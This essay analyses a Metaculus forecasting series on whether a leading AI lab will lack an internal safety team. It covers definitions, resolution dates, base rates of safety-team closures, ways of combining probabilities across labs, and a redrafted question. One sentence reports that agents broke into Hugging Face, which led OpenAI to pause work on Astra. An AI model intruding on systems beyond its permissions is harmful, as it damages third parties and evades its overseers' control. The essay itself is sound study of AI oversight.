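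The threshold looks even lower in dollars. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations takes about 3.5 million chip-hours and costs about $7 million. A company with 2,000 chips could finish it in ten or eleven weeks. The largest run would cost about $700 million at the same prices. Many companies can afford a $7 million training run, and Arb's definition puts them in the same class as OpenAI.

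Each model is compared with the largest run at the time it was trained, which widens the class a little further. A lab that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations in early 2025, when the largest run was 10²⁶, would have passed the threshold of 10²⁴. It would still count as a leading lab until early 2027, even if the threshold rose to 5 × 10²⁴ and the lab trained nothing large in the meantime.

The bar also rises with the largest run. If that run grew fourfold every year from 5 × 10²⁶, it would reach about 1.3 × 10²⁹ after four years. The bar would then be 1.3 × 10²⁷, more than twice today's largest run in the example. Small companies that couldn't keep up would drop out of the class, including any without a safety team. A forecaster could therefore give a lower probability for 2036 than for 2026 without expecting any company to hire a safety researcher.

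It is uncertain whether Metaculus kept this definition in its resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question. It may well have, since the series builds on Arb's list and the title keeps the phrase "leading AI lab". But Metaculus has used similar terms very differently. Its *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (2024) applies the phrase to 17 companies, including IBM, Baidu and Cohere but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

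At the other extreme, Metaculus has a small class called "Frontier AI labs". The site's users gave a combined estimate of six in *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023). According to Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, the class had four members in April 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would have qualified with about ten times as much computing power, so lowering the threshold by a factor of ten would have at least doubled the class.

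The forecasters may have had a small class of labs in mind. Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) covers companies that become leading labs within two years of their founding. At one point its 24 forecasters gave a combined 85% probability to three or fewer. That would be surprisingly few if $7 million were enough to qualify.

The number of companies that count matters because one without a safety team is enough for a Yes. If only six count, a Yes would be important news, because it would mean that one of the companies with the most capable models has no safety team. A Yes may mean only that a small developer never formed one if 30 companies count.

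### No team or no safety staff?

Arb did not define "internal safety team", though "internal" presumably excludes outside evaluators such as METR. The question could resolve either way for the lab whose forty safety staff were reassigned, but it would resolve Yes for the lab with only a compliance officer.

Whether a lab counts as having a safety team could also depend on the kind of work the team does. Someone who thinks a safety team must do alignment research might not count Z.ai's Safety Center, which works mainly on product safety.

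The question is also hard to resolve because labs without a safety team rarely say so. Musk's public defence of xAI's arrangement is an exception. A lab that has a team can prove it by naming the team's head, but for a company like DeepSeek, the resolver has to decide whether silence means there is no team. If it does, one secretive company could easily make the question resolve Yes. If the resolver requires evidence that a team doesn't exist, a lab could go without one for years and the question would still resolve No.

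The community prediction combines people's views of AI companies with their guesses about how Metaculus will apply its rules. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about the industry and still give probabilities of 30% and 90%.

### The forecasts

| Date of the forecasts | Forecasters | 2026 | 2030 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | Unknown | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| September 2025 | 35 | 64% | 37% | 20% |
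| Early June 2026 | 41 | Resolved Yes | 28% | 20% |

Metaculus displays a question's current forecasts beside related questions, and the later figures come from these displays. The September 2025 figures appeared beside *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023). The June 2026 figures appeared beside questions including Metaculus' *Will a Fields medalist have spent at least a year trying AI safety research* and *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026*.

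Only 41 people had made a forecast about safety teams, so a few newcomers with strong opinions could move the overall forecast by several points. By comparison, about 1,700 people had by then forecast on one of the site's most popular questions, when the first "weakly general" AI would become publicly known.

### Which day in 2026?

"In 2026" could mean one particular day or any time during the year. If it means any time, a lab that went without a safety team for one week in March would be enough for a Yes.

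The question about Fields medalists (winners of one of the highest prizes in mathematics), from the same series, suggests that the deadlines fall at the start of each year. Metaculus worded it "before the following years", and its 2026 part had resolved No by 4 June 2026. That part could not have resolved No in June if the period ran until December, so its deadline must have been the start of 2026. Metaculus also lists a No by June for the 2026 part of a question about OpenAI's "assist clause", the company's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that gets close to AGI first. The *Future of AI* series ends on 2 January 2048, which would be too early for a question covering all of 2048.

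This evidence makes 1 January 2026 the more likely date for the safety-team question but doesn't prove it, since "in" and "before" are different words. The Yes doesn't show which meaning was used, because a lab without a team on 1 January would lead to a Yes under either one. If the whole year counted, a lab that lost its team in April could also lead to a Yes.

If the date was 1 January, the events of February 2026 came too late to change the answer, including Jimmy Ba's departure from xAI and the reports that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team. But statements made in February could still have been evidence about January. For example, a former xAI employee described that month what the company had been like earlier.

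The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team began in August, so it can't have settled a question that had resolved by early June.

A Yes result alone doesn't show which lab caused it. Several of the developers discussed earlier had little or no visible safety team, but picking one would be a guess, because the definitions of "leading lab" and "safety team" are both uncertain. The lab's identity matters because only a company that had lost its team would add to the evidence on how often labs drop theirs.

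### From Yes to 28%

Metaculus has used three forms of words for questions with dates, and they allow different answers after a Yes.

| Wording | Used for | After a Yes for 2026, could 2030 resolve No? |
|---|---|---|
| "before the following years" | A Fields medalist trying safety research | No |
| "on January 1, 2030" | Safety research between frontier labs | Yes |
| "in the following years" | A leading lab with no safety team | Yes |

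The probability that a Fields medalist will have spent a year on safety research can't fall from one date to a later one, because once someone has done it, that stays true. Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier lab on safety* concerns how things stand on one day, so its probability could be lower for 2030 than for 2027 if labs were expected to stop collaborating in between.

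Arb's original wording, "by 2026", could have meant either "at any time up to 2026" or "in 2026". If Metaculus had kept that wording and meant the first, the Yes for 2026 would also have resolved the questions for 2030 and 2036, and both forecasts should have risen to 100%. The actual forecasts make sense only if each date is resolved separately. Forecasters seem to have understood the question this way from the start, because they gave lower probabilities for later dates in every record, including those from before the 2026 question resolved.

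A No for 2030 is still a demanding outcome because it requires every leading lab, including any new entrant, to have a safety team at that time. Leading labs that now lack a team would have to form one or drop out of the class. Forecasters gave Yes a 28% chance, which implies a 72% chance that no leading lab will lack a team in about four years.

Perhaps the forecasters expect the gap to close. Meta broke up a safety team in 2023 and later formed another, so a lab can reverse such a decision within a few years. The European code and the Illinois audits that start in 2028 give labs more reason to employ safety staff, though neither requires a permanent team. As the largest training runs get more expensive, the small companies least likely to have a team may also fall below the threshold.

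The other possible explanation is that few forecasters returned after the Yes resolution. The forecast for 2036 was 20% in September 2025 and still 20% in June 2026, and the number of forecasters rose by only six. It would be a coincidence if dozens of people had reconsidered and arrived at the same number.

The fall from 37% to 28% for 2030 shows that something moved, but the Yes is a poor explanation for it. Let *a* be the chance of a Yes for 2030 if 2026 resolves Yes, and *b* the chance if 2026 resolves No. In September 2025, a consistent forecaster with the community's probabilities would have satisfied this equation:

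0.64*a* + 0.36*b* = 0.37

If the Yes alone moved this person to 28%, *a* was 0.28, so *b* must have been (0.37 − 0.64 × 0.28) / 0.36, or about 0.53. The forecaster would then have believed that a leading lab was almost twice as likely to be without a team in 2030 if every leading lab had one in 2026. This is backwards, because a lab without a team this year is more likely than other labs to lack one in four years. A Yes should therefore have raised the forecast above 37%.

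The combined forecast of 41 people who disagree needn't satisfy the equation exactly, but the gap is too wide to ignore. More likely, newcomers with lower estimates joined, or existing forecasters learned something else, such as how Metaculus applies its criteria or what the new state laws require. Expectations that the gap will close probably explain why the later dates were always lower, and forecasters' inactivity may well explain why the Yes resolution raised them so little. Readers shouldn't treat 28% as the opinion of 41 people who had all considered the resolution.

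### Scoring the 2026 forecast

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from the outcome, which counts as 1 for Yes and 0 for No. It is the square of the difference, so lower is better. For the September 2025 forecast of 64%, it is:

(1 − 0.64)² = 0.13

A forecast of 50% requires no knowledge of AI and always scores 0.25. The undated forecast for 2026 was 50%, so it received that score. If the question had resolved No, the 64% forecast would have scored 0.64², or about 0.41.

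The forecasters beat a coin toss in September, but this is very weak evidence of skill. A forecaster whose 64% predictions come true 64% of the time would score 0.64 × 0.36, or 0.23, on average, barely better than a coin toss's 0.25. It would take about 190 separate questions like this for that advantage to reach twice its standard error, a common test for telling skill from luck.

The single Yes was 1.28 times as likely if the true chance was 64% as if it was 50%. Someone who thought these two chances equally plausible beforehand should now put a 56% probability on the true chance having been 64%. Someone who always answers "Yes, certainly" would have scored a perfect 0 on this question.

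Forecasters' wider record on AI is mixed. Open Philanthropy found that forecasts in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance. They were also worse than the site's usual forecasts of numerical quantities, despite the prize money. Most of them resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they may be a poor guide to forecasts made today. Forecasters did better in a later survey, where the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

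Benchmarks are easier to forecast in one important respect, because developers publish their scores and a forecaster can extend the trend from last year. No such series exists for safety teams. A forecaster has only a few disputed reorganisations to go on, and can't be sure that the people who resolve the question will judge the company the same way.

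## How can the chance for 2030 be estimated?

Metaculus users estimate a 28% chance that a leading lab will have no safety team in 2030. A forecaster can check that figure by counting how often companies have closed such teams, combining separate estimates for each lab, or working out how long a lab without a team is likely to stay that way. Nobody has good data for any of these methods. Apart from the Metaculus forecasts, every rate and probability in the calculations is illustrative.

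### Counting closures

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in a set of similar past cases (the reference class). Frontier labs have closed few safety teams, so it helps to include two AI ethics teams at large technology companies in the reference class.

Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability tried to make the site's algorithms fairer and easier to understand. Rumman Chowdhury began leading it around January 2021, according to Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021). VentureBeat reported that Twitter dismissed the whole team in November 2022, less than a week after Elon Musk became chief executive.

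Microsoft took longer to close its ethics and society team. In 2020 the team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers, who showed product teams how to apply the company's AI principles, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". He also said the team was "evolving" and that more of its work would move into product groups. But on 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned that Microsoft was closing the team.

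Montgomery's remarks were recorded in a meeting, so they are unusually direct evidence that competition can lead a company to break up a team. The case also shows that moving staff into product groups can be a step towards closing their team.

In *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, Meyer (2023) described Microsoft as having laid off its "central" ethics and society team. But Microsoft still had three other groups working on responsible AI, and it had moved most of the ethics team's members to other jobs in the company. Someone who knew only about the layoff could easily have concluded that Microsoft had no responsible AI groups left.

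The table adds these two teams to four from AI labs. It leaves out OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which did not do safety work, and its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies closing.

| Team | Ended | Years counted | Did the company have another team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | November 2022 | 1.8 | None known |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | March 2023 | 3.2 | Yes, three groups |
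| Meta, Responsible AI | 2023 | 3 (assumed) | Unclear, but it formed one later |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | 0.8 | Yes |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | 1 (assumed) | Yes |
| xAI, small safety team | By early 2026 | 2 (assumed) | No |

The six teams lasted 11.8 years between them, which gives this rate:

6 closures ÷ 11.8 team-years = 0.51 a year

At that rate, about half of all safety teams would close every year. This is far too high because the table includes only teams that closed. A fair count must also include the teams that survived, such as OpenAI's Safety Systems, Google DeepMind's alignment team and Anthropic's four groups. If there are nine surviving teams that have existed for a combined 25 years, the rate falls to 6 closures ÷ 36.8 team-years, or 16% a year.

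Even this count overrepresents teams that reporters write about, and they usually cover a team's closure but not its survival for another year. If 20 more teams have each existed for three years without publicity, and two of them closed, the rate drops to 8 ÷ 96.8, or 8%. But small teams can also close unnoticed, and if ten of the 20 did, the rate would be about 17%, much the same as before. Leaving out obscure teams therefore exaggerates the rate only if they close less often than well-known ones.

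The reference class has other weaknesses. Musk ran both Twitter and xAI, and two more of the closures were at OpenAI, so the six cases reflect the choices of only four managements. Twitter and Microsoft also closed their teams during a wave of cost-cutting, when, according to Fortune (2023), ethics research was among the first things technology companies cut. The leading AI labs, by contrast, are now growing quickly.

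### From closed teams to labs with none

At most three of the six closures, those at Twitter, xAI and perhaps Meta, left a company without a safety team. Large developers usually have several safety teams that do different jobs, and a manager who closes one can point to the others. When OpenAI closed Superalignment, it still needed Safety Systems for its next release.

If each safety team has a 16% chance of closing in any year and is never replaced, a lab with one team has a 50% chance of losing it within four years. A lab with three teams has a 13% chance of losing all of them in that time, if the closures are independent. They often aren't, because a new chief executive or a bad year can end all three.

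Counting companies is simpler than counting teams. Suppose the companies that had safety teams kept at least one for a combined 30 years. Three of them losing their last team would then be a rate of 10% a year. Excluding Musk's two companies, which account for about four of those years, leaves one loss in 26 years, or about 4% a year, and that one case, Meta's, is uncertain. Because the estimate depends so heavily on one owner and one unclear case, it shows only that a typical lab's yearly chance of losing its last team is probably nearer 5% than 50%.

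### Adding up the labs

The Metaculus question resolves Yes if even one leading lab has no team, so a forecaster also needs to combine the chances for different labs. If *p* is the chance that a particular lab has no team, then 1 − *p* is the chance that it has one. Multiplying these for all the labs gives the chance that every lab has a team, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one doesn't:

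chance of at least one = 1 − Π(1 − *p*)

The symbol Π means "multiply these together". Suppose five labs have chances of 1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. The first two might have several well-established safety teams, and the owner of the last might see no need for one.

1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.40

The chance that at least one of the five labs has no safety team is about 40%, even though four of them are very likely to have one. Most of the 40% comes from the fifth lab, since the chance that at least one of the other four has no team is 14%.

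A looser definition of "leading" would include many smaller companies. If 15 more labs had a 10% chance each, the total would rise to about 88%, even with the estimates for the first five labs unchanged. So the number of labs counted affects the total more than careful judgement about Anthropic or Google DeepMind does.

The formula assumes that the labs are independent, so knowing what one lab does wouldn't change the estimate for the others. In practice, the same event can affect several labs. A new law could lead several small labs to form teams in the same year, and a fall in investment could make them all cut staff.

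Suppose there is a 20% chance of a bad future in which each of the 15 small labs has a 46% chance of lacking a team, and that otherwise each has a 1% chance. Each small lab's overall chance is still 10%, because (0.20 × 0.46) + (0.80 × 0.01) = 0.10. But the small labs without teams are now concentrated in the bad future, and in most other futures every small lab has a team. The chance that at least one of the 15 lacks a team therefore falls from 79% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of all 20 labs does falls from 88% to 59%. If the 20 labs were as closely linked as these probabilities allow, the chance for all 20 would be only 30%, the same as the riskiest lab's own chance of lacking a team.

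The choice of resolution rule also links the labs' outcomes. DeepSeek and Mistral would probably both count as lacking a safety team if the resolvers treat silence as proof that a lab has none, but neither would under a stricter rule. A forecaster should therefore estimate how likely each rule is, work out the total under each, and average the two totals, weighting each by its rule's likelihood.

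The formula can also be used to calculate the average chance per lab from the total. A total of 28% requires an average of about 5% each for six independent labs, or about 1.6% each for 20. A 1.6% chance is reasonable for Anthropic, but very low as an average for 20 companies that include small developers with no published safety policy.

### One lab over four years

The question resolved Yes for 2026, so according to Metaculus at least one leading lab had no dedicated safety team. The simplest way for the 2030 question to resolve Yes too is for that lab to still have no such team.

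Suppose a lab without a team has a 20% chance of forming one in any year, and a lab with a team has a 5% chance of dropping it. If *P* is the chance that the lab has no team this year, next year's chance is:

0.80*P* + 0.05(1 − *P*)

The first part covers a lab that still hasn't formed a team, and the second covers a lab that had one and dropped it. The chance starts at 100% in 2026 and falls to 80% in 2027, 65% in 2028, 54% in 2029 and 45% in 2030.

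For this lab's chance of having no team in 2030 to be as low as 28%, its yearly chance of forming one would have to be about 31%. That is possible but optimistic given the limited evidence. Meta formed a new team after breaking one up in 2023, while Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI aren't known to have formed one in recent years. If the four companies spent a combined nine years without a team, one new team is a rate of about 11% a year, which would leave the lab with a 65% chance of having no team in 2030. Illinois' audits and the European code could raise that rate.

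The lab could also stop being a "leading" one. With the original 20% and 5% rates, a 38% chance of dropping out by 2030 would lower the 45% to 28%. A chance that high seems plausible for a small company that can't afford ever larger training runs, but less so for xAI, which has SpaceX's backing.

Combining the 45% for this lab with the 1%, 1%, 3% and 10% for the four others raises the estimate again, to 53%. The Metaculus forecast of 28% therefore looks low, unless "leading" covers very few companies or the resolvers require strong evidence that a lab has no team. The inputs are guesses, so 53% is no better established than 28%. But someone who believes the lower figure should be able to explain which lab will form a team, which will no longer count as leading, or why the resolvers will be strict.

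### How similar questions fared

Forecasters have answered several other questions about safety measures at AI companies, and some have already resolved.

| Question | Forecasters | Result or latest known forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee before 2025 | 21 | OpenAI Yes, Anthropic No, Google DeepMind No |
| Pausing a model over dangerous capabilities before 2025 | 52 | No for all three labs |
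| Outside evaluation of a lab's models before 2026 | 95 | Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 4%, xAI 3% (late 2025) |
| A frontier model released in 2029 without outside evaluation | 63 | 75% (June 2026) |
| Every frontier lab collaborating with another on safety research on 1 January 2030 | 51 | 11% (June 2026) |

On board risk committees, jleibowich and will_aldred asked about each of three labs separately, and only the OpenAI question resolved Yes. Asking separately helps because a single question about whether "a leading lab" would create a committee would have resolved Yes and hidden that the other two labs did not. During the period that the OpenAI question covered, the company also closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, so a new committee is poor evidence that a company is keeping its safety staff.

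*Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) produced three Nos, which lost their relevance in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some work on Astra. Forecasters could not have predicted from a No for 2024 that agents would break into Hugging Face. Similar surprises could also affect forecasts about safety teams in 2030.

Metaculus users at one point gave Google DeepMind a 50% chance of meeting the criteria for outside evaluation before 2026, compared with 25% for Microsoft and 11% for xAI. All three figures had fallen sharply by late 2025. Forecasts often fall this way when a deadline approaches and nothing has happened. Forecasts about safety teams don't get the same correction, because a lab can disband its team at any time before the deadline.

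The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile with the safety-team forecast, which implies a 72% chance that every leading lab will have a team. The forecast for *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025) rose from 60% in October 2025 to 75% by the following June. Forecasters therefore gave only a 25% chance that every frontier model released in 2029 would have an outside evaluation. In Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate*, they gave only an 11% chance that every frontier lab would collaborate on safety research.

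These views can be consistent, since keeping a safety team is the least demanding of the three measures. A lab can employ five safety researchers without inviting outsiders in or working with a rival. But each measure requires every company in a group to act, so it fails if even one refuses. Forecasters seem to have taken that risk seriously on the other two questions, but much less so on the one about teams.

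### A market that ended with its team

Manifold, where people bet play money on questions that other users write, has a closer precedent. *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* gave the team until 2027, but would resolve No early if the team "dissolves or significantly reorganizes" before announcing a breakthrough. It resolved No on 17 May 2024, when OpenAI dissolved the team.

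The question was vague. Its creator wanted an advance as important for alignment as the Transformer (the design behind modern language models) was for deep learning, admitted that this was subjective, and promised not to bet. In the comments on Manifold Markets, traders argued over whether understanding how a model adds numbers would be enough. They never had to settle the argument, because the team clearly no longer existed.

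"Significantly reorganizes" is useful because it covers changes that a company would not call a closure. In the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team, the one fact both sides accept is that the company divided the work among several leads, and a question with this clause could have resolved on that fact. But a harmless change of structure would also have counted as the end of the team, so the clause is too broad for a question about whether a lab has a team at all.

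Manifold Markets' *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* had a similar clause and relied on the judgement of Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Naming a judge did not remove the ambiguity. One trader asked whether Yudkowsky's or OpenAI's list of "core technical challenges" counted, and what would happen if Yudkowsky died. The creator would have preferred to hear from Yudkowsky directly, but resolved the market No on 20 May after interpreting something Yudkowsky had reposted.

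### Unclear rules and small crowds

Good forecasters can lose when they misjudge how somebody will apply the rules. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market about the United States and Iran whose price fell almost to zero because traders agreed that the rescue operation for an F-15E fighter did not meet the criteria, but the market resolved the other way. Under a standard method of grading traders, the losers would count as unskilled, although they had responded sensibly to public information. The 2026 result on safety teams has the same problem, since some people who forecast a low probability may have been right about the labs and wrong about the definition.

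Disputes over the results of prediction-market contracts are rare. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) examined 529,408 contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet real money, and found that users had formally challenged 1,634 results, or 0.31%. The rate was 0.15% when a sports official supplied the result and 1.01% when a contract had no identifiable source for it. The odds of a dispute were 23% higher for each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the contract's rules.

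Contracts with at least one clause about unusual cases, such as postponed events or missing sources, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute compared with contracts that had none. Among contracts with such clauses, those that covered more cases had much lower odds. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that people add these clauses when they expect trouble, and that covering more cases may then help. They can't show that better drafting prevents disputes, because the contracts differ in other ways. Many of the contracts also concern sports scores or cryptocurrency prices, which are much easier to check than a company's staffing.

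In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions and other agents resolve them. The questions were inspired by news stories and by the reasoning behind revenue forecasts for large American companies. An expert checked 100 of them and found that three should have had no result. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimated that about 4% of their questions were unusable, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 8%, so the agents may not be better than people at writing questions.

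They report that some of the hardest questions to resolve required verifying that something had not happened, when it would not have been widely reported if it had. An attack by one country on another would be widely reported, so the absence of reports is good evidence that there was none. But a safety team at a secretive company may exist without ever appearing in the news.

Bosse and colleagues also tested whether breaking a question up improves forecasts. For 500 questions, agents first researched and forecast three to five smaller questions, then used the results to answer the main one. The average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain is small, and all the questions resolved within about three months, but the result somewhat supports estimating each lab's chance before combining the estimates.

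Another reason for caution about the 28% is that it comes from only 41 Metaculus forecasters. Combined forecasts are usually better than most of the individual ones, but *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), a study of professional forecasts of economic indicators, found that this was true in less than 70% of its experiments. Those professionals also had years of published data, which is much more evidence than the handful of reorganisations available to the Metaculus forecasters.

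*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, said that little was known about how well people forecast technology many years ahead. It classed forecasts of two to five years as mid-term and anything longer as long-term. The June 2026 forecast for 2030 is therefore mid-term and the 20% forecast for 2036 is long-term, so the 2036 figure deserves even less confidence.

### A better question

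Bosse and colleagues told their agents to define every important term, to use a source that would certainly exist on the deadline, and to write questions that a person could check in about ten minutes. They also recommended measurable substitutes for vague events, such as more than ten missiles fired in a day instead of "war". A question about safety teams that follows this advice might look like this:

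*On 1 January 2030 (UTC), will each of these labs have a publicly documented safety team?*

1. The labs are Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. Each gets a separate answer: "team", "embedded staff only" or "neither documented".
2. A lab has a team if at least five people work full-time on safety under a head whose main job is safety and who sets their priorities. Safety means alignment research, dangerous-capability evaluations or safeguards. Information security, public relations and policy advice do not count.
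3. A lab has embedded staff only if at least five people work full-time on safety but the managers of research or product groups set their priorities. People who do safety work alongside another main job do not count.
4. If the evidence supports neither answer, the result is "neither documented", even if the company has published nothing at all.
5. Evidence must date from between 1 July 2029 and 31 January 2030. It can be the lab's own publications, official filings, statements by named executives, or news reports based on documents or named sources. Staff profiles can help to establish how many people there are. Anonymous claims are not enough by themselves.
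6. If a lab merges or changes its name, its answer follows the group that trains its models. If it no longer trains any, its part of the question has no result.
7. If the evidence conflicts, three people whom the site names when the question opens will decide by majority and publish their reasons.

The minimum of five people is low enough that a resolver can check it by finding five names. It would exclude xAI's team, which reportedly had two or three people, and include Z.ai's Safety Center, which says it has more than ten. A higher minimum might exclude a small team that uses AI agents for much of its research.

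Under the rule on embedded staff, the answer for the lab that moved forty people into five product groups depends on who sets their priorities. If product managers do, the answer is "embedded staff only". If each group of eight has its own safety head who does, the lab has five teams. Some readers will find that too generous, because nobody below the chief executive would see all the results, but answering a question about who sees the results would require much more inside information.

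On evidence from mid-2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Z.ai would probably count as having teams. So would Meta, if a resolver could find five members. OpenAI would qualify through Safety Systems, regardless of what had happened to Preparedness. Alibaba would be a close call between embedded staff and no documented staff. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek would most likely be classed as "neither documented".

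A lab can receive that answer and still have safety staff, because the draft measures what companies disclose as well as what they do. If it measured only what they do, resolvers would have to prove that a secretive company has no team, which they can rarely do. A company that dislikes the answer can also change it easily by publishing the name of its head of safety and the size of the team.

The fixed list would miss any important lab that appears before 2030. Metaculus could fix this by opening a new version each year with an updated list. If it asked about the nine labs every January from 2027 to 2030, forecasters would have 36 results to learn from instead of one. Many would repeat the previous year's answer, but the few that changed would show how often labs form and drop teams, two rates that were guesses in the four-year calculation.
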